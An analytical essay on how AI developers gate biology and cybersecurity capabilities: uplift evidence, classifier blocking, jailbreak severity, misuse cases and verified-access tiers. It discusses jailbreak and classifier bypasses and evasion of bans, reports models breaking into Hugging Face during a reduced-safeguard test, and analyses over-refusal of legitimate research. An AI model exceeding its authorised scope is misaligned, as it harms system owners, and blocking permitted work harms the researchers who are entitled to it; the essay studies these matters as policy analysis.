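The evidence for uplift is the least settled part of the argument. In August Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, meaning capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". On 1 September it reported that Mythos 5.1, a more capable model, still fell short of the next risk tier in its safety policy. Its tests included attacks by experts and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. Later that month it wrote that the evidence on today's models was "no longer certain" and that it had strengthened the safeguards out of caution. These statements are compatible, since a model might give real uplift without reaching the next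 tier, but the August statement was the most confident.

The models are good at useful biology. In tests by two outside organisations, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets attached to them as intended, compared with the 10–15% that is typical in the field. This ability is valuable to drug developers, but the result doesn't measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

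A biological attack also requires someone with a laboratory, materials and practical skill to act on a model's design. In security, a model can both write an exploit and run it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. The same level of expertise in a model may therefore help an attacker less in biology than in security. This difference could shrink, because Anthropic has previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment directly. Carter and Butchello warn that AI tools connected to laboratory robots may need extra oversight.

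Uplift also depends on how capable the fallback model is. In a protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. If that small gap is typical, sending a request to the newest Opus model would withhold very little capability unless that model also had strong biology safeguards. Anthropic sends biology requests to the older Opus 5 instead.

Together, the four claims strongly support strict limits on work that could make infectious diseases more dangerous, even if it is uncertain how much a model would help. The case for blocking the rest of professional biology is weaker because the worst outcome there is much less severe.

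### Vaccines and medicines that need dangerous knowledge

Some treatments depend on knowledge that could also be used to cause harm. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic gives both examples to explain why harmful and beneficial requests are hard to tell apart. The examples also show that blocking such requests can hinder medical research.

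If a developer blocks biology requests because harm to people is hard to repair, it also slows research on vaccines and medicines, the closest equivalent to a software patch. Security researchers raise the same objection when a model refuses to fix code, but delays in biology may lead to deaths. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited if a drug had arrived a year earlier.

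The fallback to Opus 5 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Opus 5 is capable, and scientists can still use it for much of their work. But Anthropic said in August that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development, so the scientists who would gain most from the strongest model need special permission to use it.

Examining a biology request more closely often doesn't show whether the user intends harm. Carter and Butchello give the example of an AI tool that predicts how deadly or contagious a new virus is. A vaccine team needs that prediction, and someone who wants to design a more dangerous variant could use it too. A better classifier can let through questions about hay fever, but it cannot separate these two users, because they want the same answer.

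### Successful bypasses and blocked biologists

A jailbreak in biology can do lasting damage even if the developer closes it the same day, because dangerous biological knowledge stays useful and whoever has it can pass it on. A software exploit obtained from a jailbroken model becomes much less useful once owners install the patch. Monitoring after the event is also less useful in biology for this reason. In both fields it may identify the account, but in security the developer can also warn the owner of the vulnerable system, who can then repair it.

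This is why a developer might tolerate a narrow bypass in security but treat a comparable one in biology as urgent. Anthropic's draft severity scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, so there is no common measure of severity for the two fields. The company's rewards are consistent with this difference, though, because it has offered money for universal jailbreaks in biology but pays nothing through its open programme for cyber jailbreaks.

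A bypass isn't serious just because it involves biology. In June, someone who got Fable past its classifiers to explain hay fever would have gained nothing beyond what the fallback offered. Making a biological weapon takes many steps, most of them outside the model, so one dangerous answer is rarely enough. Universal jailbreaks are therefore the main worry in biology too.

A biologist whose request Fable blocks has not circumvented anything, because they asked openly and received an answer from the model Anthropic chose to answer blocked requests. This is true whether the classifier blocked a question about asthma medicine by mistake or blocked one about vaccine research as Anthropic intended, even though the work was legitimate. Reporting a mistaken block or applying for verified access isn't circumvention either.

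A developer searching stored traffic for misuse might find a hundred blocked requests from one account. These might come from an attacker trying one approach after another, but a vaccine researcher could easily produce as many in a week of ordinary work. In the cases where Anthropic banned biologists, the users had also hidden their identity or location.

### The researchers who concealed their work

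Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them concerned biology, of which three involved research on viruses and two involved venoms and toxins. In all five, people used Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it and took steps to hide this. Some also obscured the purpose of their research or what they were studying.

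Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries because the people involved are working scientists, and wrote that it does "not assert that they intended harm". The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* suggests more than Anthropic claimed. Anthropic said that the work could support weapons development, which is also true of much ordinary research on infectious disease.

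Hiding one's location is weak evidence of a harmful purpose, because anyone in an excluded country has to do it to use Claude. Anthropic's own figures support this. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Hiding the purpose of the work is more suspicious, though companies and government laboratories sometimes have innocent reasons for secrecy.

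People can describe the purpose of their work honestly and still be wrong about it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's real aim. If a model had asked them what their work was for, they would have honestly given a reassuring answer.

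The cases are weak evidence of how much the strongest models would help, since none involved Fable or Mythos. In one, classifiers on Anthropic's better models left a researcher able to use only its weakest ones, and the company judged that their help was mainly clerical. In another, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. That saved a lot of time, but a competent scientist could have gotten that kind of help elsewhere. Anthropic does not present the cases as evidence that Claude is now making a biological attack more likely.

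These cases show the limits of blocking. The work on toxins went ahead largely undisturbed, because Anthropic had designed the classifiers on those models to stop novices from making known weapons of mass harm. In one of the virus cases, the operator of a service for researchers regained access within days of a ban and used other companies' models for the requests that Claude would refuse. As in security, one developer's stricter safeguards can move the work elsewhere.

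Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot allow the beneficial uses of frontier models' biological capabilities while blocking the harmful ones, and that the only safe way to offer these capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The first claim is well supported, because well-meaning and malicious users send the same request. The second depends on whether a developer can find out who is trustworthy.

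### Verified access for life scientists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life scientists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August. At the start of September, only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By the time Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2, life science researchers could apply, and Anthropic was giving the model to organisations it had vetted.

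The programme relaxes only the safeguards that interfere with professional research and development, so a participant who designs proteins doesn't gain help with writing exploits. Anthropic has also offered exceptions on a smaller scale. In its summer call for rare disease projects, it said that those likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

One of OpenAI's arrangements, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, covers its mainline models and is for organisations. The applicant must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. Once approved, the organisation may use the access only for the activities described in its application, which can include vaccine and drug development, clinical work, data analysis and biosafety research.

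OpenAI also asks organisations to protect against misuse by insiders. The terms require a way to report misconduct, regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. Those who want GPT-Rosalind, a model for frontier life science research, must apply for it separately.

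OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and what it plans to do. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects than the public does, but even for them the models block anything associated with weaponisation or other acute risks, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

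NTI's framework, published in January 2026, covers specialised AI tools trained on biological data rather than general models such as Claude. Carter and Butchello based it on case studies, interviews with 15 experts and a workshop. They sort tools into four levels of risk. A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact would be at the lowest level, and one trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and tested against new laboratory data would be at the highest.

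Who may use a tool depends on its level and on how the developer provides it. Someone who downloads the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and nobody can recall it. If the developer hosts the model online, it can watch for unusual activity and keep the safeguards on. The framework therefore allows looser checks for hosted tools.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
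|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Such users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Such users with a specific project that requires it | Such users with a reason to use the tool |

A developer would establish that someone is a legitimate user by checking their email address or phone number and their link to a relevant institution. To accept their reason for using the tool, the developer would also confirm their identity, for instance by a video call or an official document, and look for publications or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, it would examine funding documents or ask a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from the ones DNA suppliers carry out on customers, and offer them as guidance. Nobody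 has yet measured how many malicious users the checks would stop.

Checks like these can exclude honest scientists. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A researcher at a small laboratory may have no institutional email address and few publications. The experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to make the decision. Carter and Butchello also point out that hosted access can help poorer laboratories, which may lack the computers and expertise to run a downloaded model.

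The same checks may admit some of the people they are meant to keep out. At least one of the researchers in Anthropic's September cases worked in a credible institution, and two were in state-supported programmes. They might well have had the affiliation, publications and funding documents that the framework requires at its highest level. A real scientist working on a real project can still contribute to a weapons programme, perhaps without knowing it. To detect that, a developer would have to judge the institution as well as the applicant, and governments usually know more about foreign laboratories than AI companies do.

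## Relaxing safeguards for verified users

OpenAI and Anthropic cannot tell from a request whether the user has permission to attack the target system. Both companies therefore check the person or organisation behind the account and relax their security safeguards for those who pass. OpenAI began doing this in February 2026, and its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the aim as removing obstacles for people who work in good faith while still stopping misuse.

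In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton compares Anthropic's programme with American banks' know-your-customer rules. A bank must tie every account to a real identity, and it can be liable for what a criminal customer does with the money even if it chose not to look. But verifying a tester's identity does not establish who owns the server under test, just as verifying a bank customer's identity does not establish where the money came from.

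### What the programmes check

A developer can ask applicants to prove who they are, that they do security work and that they are authorised to test a particular system. OpenAI's Daybreak programme and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program ask for the following.

| Programme | Identity | Profession | Authorisation for a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | Identity check | Review of the intended use | The user's promise |
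| OpenAI, organisations | Business check | Review of the organisation's security work, with a separate approval for the higher tier | The organisation's promise |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Photo ID or business registration | Description of the work | Acceptance of the terms |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Business check | Certifications, accreditations, published work or test reports | In-house and government teams confirm that someone with authority approves each test |
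| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Business check, reviewed with the US government | Explanation of work that Red Team Access does not allow | Evidence of authority to test that type of system |

Both companies check identity quite thoroughly. Anthropic publishes the evidence of profession it asks for in Red Team Access, while OpenAI describes its own checks only in general terms. The checks on authorisation are the weakest. OpenAI restricts its programme to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test, but relies on them to comply. Neither programme asks each system's owner to confirm the test.

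Verification helps because people who have given their names have more to lose, and the share of attackers among them should be lower, which justifies a narrower safety margin. But each attacker who passes verification can do more damage, because the model refuses fewer of their requests.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model for security work at the time. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. Even trusted users could not use the models to steal data, create malware or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

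In April OpenAI added access tiers and a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, whereas Anthropic had just given Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, said that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's approach was closer to Anthropic's than this suggests, because OpenAI also limited its most permissive model at first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

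GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

The current structure dates from 10 August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models with looser safeguards, for work such as code review, malware analysis and patch testing. Daybreak Red adds the specialised models, for penetration testing and exploit development. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue.

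On 5 November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which even Red customers need separate approval to use. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that the model sends more frequent check-ins to OpenAI when someone asks for high-risk work. OpenAI says the model outperforms GPT-6 Astra, its leading general model that autumn, on most security tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. In May, top-tier access mainly meant fewer refusals, but by November it also meant a stronger model, which makes vetting mistakes more harmful.

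### One request at different levels of access

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, it published answers to the same request at different levels of access. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the task as defensive. A user wants a proof of concept for a published vulnerability in a web framework to check that a fix worked.

When an ordinary user asked GPT-5.5 to write the exploit, either a classifier flagged the chat or the model declined and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. For a verified user, the same model built a small vulnerable server and an exploit for it, ran both and wrote the documentation.

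In OpenAI's next example, the user asked the model to run the exploit against a live website, using a harmless command. GPT-5.5 declined even for a verified user, and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the tool, then tested it on a local copy.

OpenAI chose these examples as illustrations, so they do not show how often each outcome occurs. They do show that the programme relies on account status instead of evidence in the request. Neither request included any information about ownership. In the first example, the only difference between the refusal and the exploit was the account's status. In the second, GPT-5.5-Cyber could not determine whether the user had permission to attack the website.

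### How often the models respond

For the August launch, OpenAI measured how often its models respond to advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. It calls this measure the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
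| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The 2% for Daybreak Blue is surprisingly low for a tier meant to help defenders, but the number comes from OpenAI itself, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports the same one. It is so low because OpenAI's refusals come from both its classifiers and the model's own training. At the launch, OpenAI said that Blue removed the classifiers' blocks on security work. The trained refusals remained, and they alone stopped 98% of these requests.

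Removing OpenAI's classifiers changed almost nothing for advanced offensive work, so the company had to train a different model. Anthropic seems to be in the opposite position, because Fable's refusals come mostly from classifiers. OpenAI's classifiers may still catch attackers who have used prompts to get past the model's trained refusals, which a test with plain requests would not show.

The 2% is also weak evidence about the work that Blue is for, because most requests in the test belong in Red. OpenAI has not published a similar rate for malware analysis or patch testing, where its classifiers did block legitimate work. The 2% doesn't apply to all offensive work either. In ExploitBench, which tests building exploits for Chrome, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns, so it evidently agreed to build exploits there. OpenAI doesn't explain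 the difference, but the rate must depend heavily on which requests are in the test.

ExploitBench also shows why a model's willingness to respond is a poor measure of success. OpenAI counts a request as completed if the model responds to it, whether or not the resulting code works. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at exploiting known flaws in another benchmark, ExploitGym. It did worse than Sol in a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. A researcher whose requests Sol does not refuse may therefore be better off with Sol.

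The 95% completion rate doesn't measure how often GPT-5.6-Cyber responds to requests it should refuse. In one of OpenAI's published examples, the user asks for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and reads the browser's protected login data. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused the request, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it. Testers need such tools to find out what an intruder could reach, but thieves also use them to steal accounts, so a higher completion rate is an improvement only if the people with access are doing legitimate security work.

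### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's general models block most security work beyond everyday coding, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Since 6 October, the combined Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program has covered Mythos, Opus and Sonnet at three levels.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Penetration tests, exploit development, imitation of real attackers | Tests of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
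| Applicants | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access show a physical identity document and describe their work, and they may also have to take a live selfie. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's application instructions do not list such a record as a requirement.

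Red Team Access has much stricter requirements. A company's own red team needs proof of an established security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a bug bounty that has paid outsiders for at least a year. It must also name its leader and show certifications, public work or a redacted test report. A testing firm can qualify with one strong piece of evidence, such as a recent credit for a CVE or an official accreditation. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted document from a recent job.

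In its published list, Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that each test has the owner's approval, but it does not ask this of testing firms, even though they attack other people's systems. Before it lets the firms work for clients, Anthropic asks how their service runs, what customers receive and which company officer signs off on it.

Specialized Access is for teams that can show what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Claims Journal reports that Glasswing's members move into Specialized Access. Operating critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic advises most of these operators to apply for Defense Access.

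Every tier still forbids mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Members must also let Anthropic store their data, and those with an existing exemption may use it only for internal work.

The programme has changed a little since October. The first version of the rules covered Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and the 2 December copy adds Mythos 5.2. Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. From 15 December, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login, and programs will no longer be able to connect with long-lived keys.

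### Giving users the result instead of the model

A developer can also withhold direct access to a model and share only its outputs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model.

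Since 21 August, business customers have been able to run Mythos 5 inside the code scanner Claude Security. They choose a repository, and the product returns a list of flaws, each with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. Customers never interact with Mythos directly, and a scan doesn't give them access to it elsewhere.

Anthropic applies the same principle to companies that serve other customers. A security firm can get approval to use Claude for its clients if its staff operate the model and review the results before clients see them. A firm can also build a defensive product around Claude if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. In August, OpenAI started allowing partners such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM to build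 its models into security products, but ordinary Daybreak members may not use their access to serve customers.

This arrangement solves part of the problem. A thief could still submit a company's stolen code for a scan and get a list of flaws useful to an attacker, but could not get the product to write exploits. The list also adds less risk than it did before September, when Anthropic began letting everyone search source code for flaws with Fable 5.1.

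Defenders who use a finished product lose some flexibility in exchange. An engineer who doubts that a patch blocks every route to a flaw may want to try another attack, and a product that returns a finding and a fix may not allow this. Finished products suit organisations that have nobody able to direct a model. The free scans that Anthropic (2026) offers open-source projects work this way, so volunteers receive more reports but have no more time to deal with them.

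### Stolen accounts

Anyone who takes over a verified account gains its privileges. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to have a physical security key, a small device that holds a login secret nobody can copy. A login method stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. Existing users had until 1 October to comply. An attacker who tricks a member into revealing a password cannot log in without the key, but one who controls a computer where the member is already logged in may not need to log in.

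Programs often connect to a model with an API key, a long password stored in a file, which is easier to steal. Anthropic currently lets Defense Access members use such keys if they expire within seven days, which still gives a thief plenty of time to write an exploit. Anthropic's two upper tiers already require organisations to switch the keys off in its developer console, and Defense Access will require the same from 15 December. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts programs' requests only from network addresses the customer has registered, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

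These measures make theft considerably harder, but a member who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good.

### Insiders, and models that exceed their instructions

A verified employee can misuse access without stealing anything. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of people who could, and its two upper tiers require background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic relies on organisations to confirm they have these measures. Defense Access is looser because on a Team plan, which smaller companies use, approval applies to every user, including those who do no security work.

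Monitoring is the main protection against an insider who has passed the verification checks. It can show that a user is attacking a system, but another tester may be doing the same under contract, so the developer still has to find out who owns the target.

Members also worry about what else developers do with the records. CyberScoop reported on 5 November that OpenAI had begun telling people with Daybreak Blue on personal accounts that it would use their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some users objected that this would train models to compete with their businesses. Matin, by then OpenAI's safety lead, said members could still opt out of training and OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. OpenAI's first message had given a much broader purpose, and people who study undisclosed flaws have good reason to want the narrower promise in writing.

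A model can also exceed its authorisation without the user intending it. OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face during a test in which their refusals had been reduced, and the company acknowledges that reduced safeguards carry risks from "misuse or misalignment". It has since trained GPT-6 Cyber in a simulation of that incident. Eric Wallace, a researcher at OpenAI, said the aim was a model that follows instructions about which parts of a company it may touch. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that stays within "the scope that researchers set". Staying within that scope should prevent accidents during honest tests, but it does not protect against a user who had no right to set the scope.

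### Independent and foreign researchers

Verification favours people who already have credentials, an employer and the right nationality. Katie Moussouris complained in July that most organisations needing help would never qualify for Mythos. October's changes partly addressed this by letting independent researchers with a paid Claude plan apply for Defense Access and use Mythos for defensive work. A freelance bug hunter can now check whether a flaw is real, but individuals still cannot apply for Red Team Access, the tier for exploit development. To get it, they would have to register a business and, under the rules for small firms, find a second certified tester.

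OpenAI treats individuals in a similar way. In August it described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals and organisations, but individuals can now apply only for Blue, although a few have Red as an exception. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users.

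Money is another barrier, and OpenAI has done more to remove it. Mboizi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* that in September the company committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support over six months. A subsidy helps a hospital that could pass the checks but could not afford access. OpenAI says it cannot approve researchers in countries where Daybreak is unavailable, so a subsidy does not help them.

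Such limits have a security purpose, since a developer can't easily verify a document from a country whose authorities won't cooperate. But they also exclude researchers who could find flaws in software that people use everywhere.

### Company discretion and the government's part

Companies grant approval at their discretion and can withdraw it. Anthropic may narrow or end access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company weighs, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, which seems to let it favour some applicants over others.

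The secrecy is partly justified, because explaining why a false identity failed would help the next one succeed. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and keep any lower tier they have qualified for. Neither programme offers an appeal to anyone outside the company. This matters most for a firm whose business depends on this access and whose competitor may still have it.

The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. This is reasonable for tests of American power grids or payment systems, since officials are better placed than an AI company to know who may attack them. It is harder to justify for tests abroad. A European grid operator that wanted this tier to test its own equipment would have to go through a review involving the US government, which cut off every foreign user of Mythos for two weeks in June. Anthropic describes no joint review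 for its other two tiers, which cover most defenders' needs.

### Evidence of misuse

How well verification works depends on how many verified users turn out to be attackers. In its August announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that this could happen but gave no count of misuse cases or closed accounts. Anthropic's programme rules cover when it may remove members but not how many it has removed. Without these figures, outsiders cannot compare the programmes or tell whether a stricter check is worth the defenders it excludes.

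Some evidence suggests that the checks can fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected and apologised. It asked the account holders, honest users included, to apply again under the current requirements, without guaranteeing that they would regain access. OpenAI has not said what the fault was, how many accounts it affected or whether anyone misused them.

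### Blocks that remain after approval

Approved users still get refusals. OpenAI announced in August that Daybreak Blue removed the system-level guardrails, but later cautioned in its guidance that classifiers and the model may still stop a request that looks offensive, abusive or too ambiguous. Anthropic tells members to expect some refusals of permitted work while it reduces false positives.

Many of these blocks have a mundane cause, which may be a wrong setting, an older key or a model outside the user's tier. OpenAI's approval has no effect until an administrator turns Daybreak on for the right people or project. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, users signed in through ChatGPT must also turn it on before making a request. These steps keep the looser safeguards away from work that doesn't need them. OpenAI suggests that new members test their access with the proof-of-concept task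 it published in May, and warns that they may still get refusals even with a correct setup.

If an organisation exceeds its limit of Red Team or Specialized users in Anthropic's console, all its workspaces lose the programme's access until it is back within the limit. Each administrator counts towards the limit as a user.

The companies tell users to contact support, which may be enough for a research project but is too slow during a break-in. The intruder at Hugging Face moved through the company's systems over a single weekend. Anthropic aims to approve Defense Access applications in two days, and customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days. A company that applies after discovering an attack will probably have to investigate with whatever model it already has.
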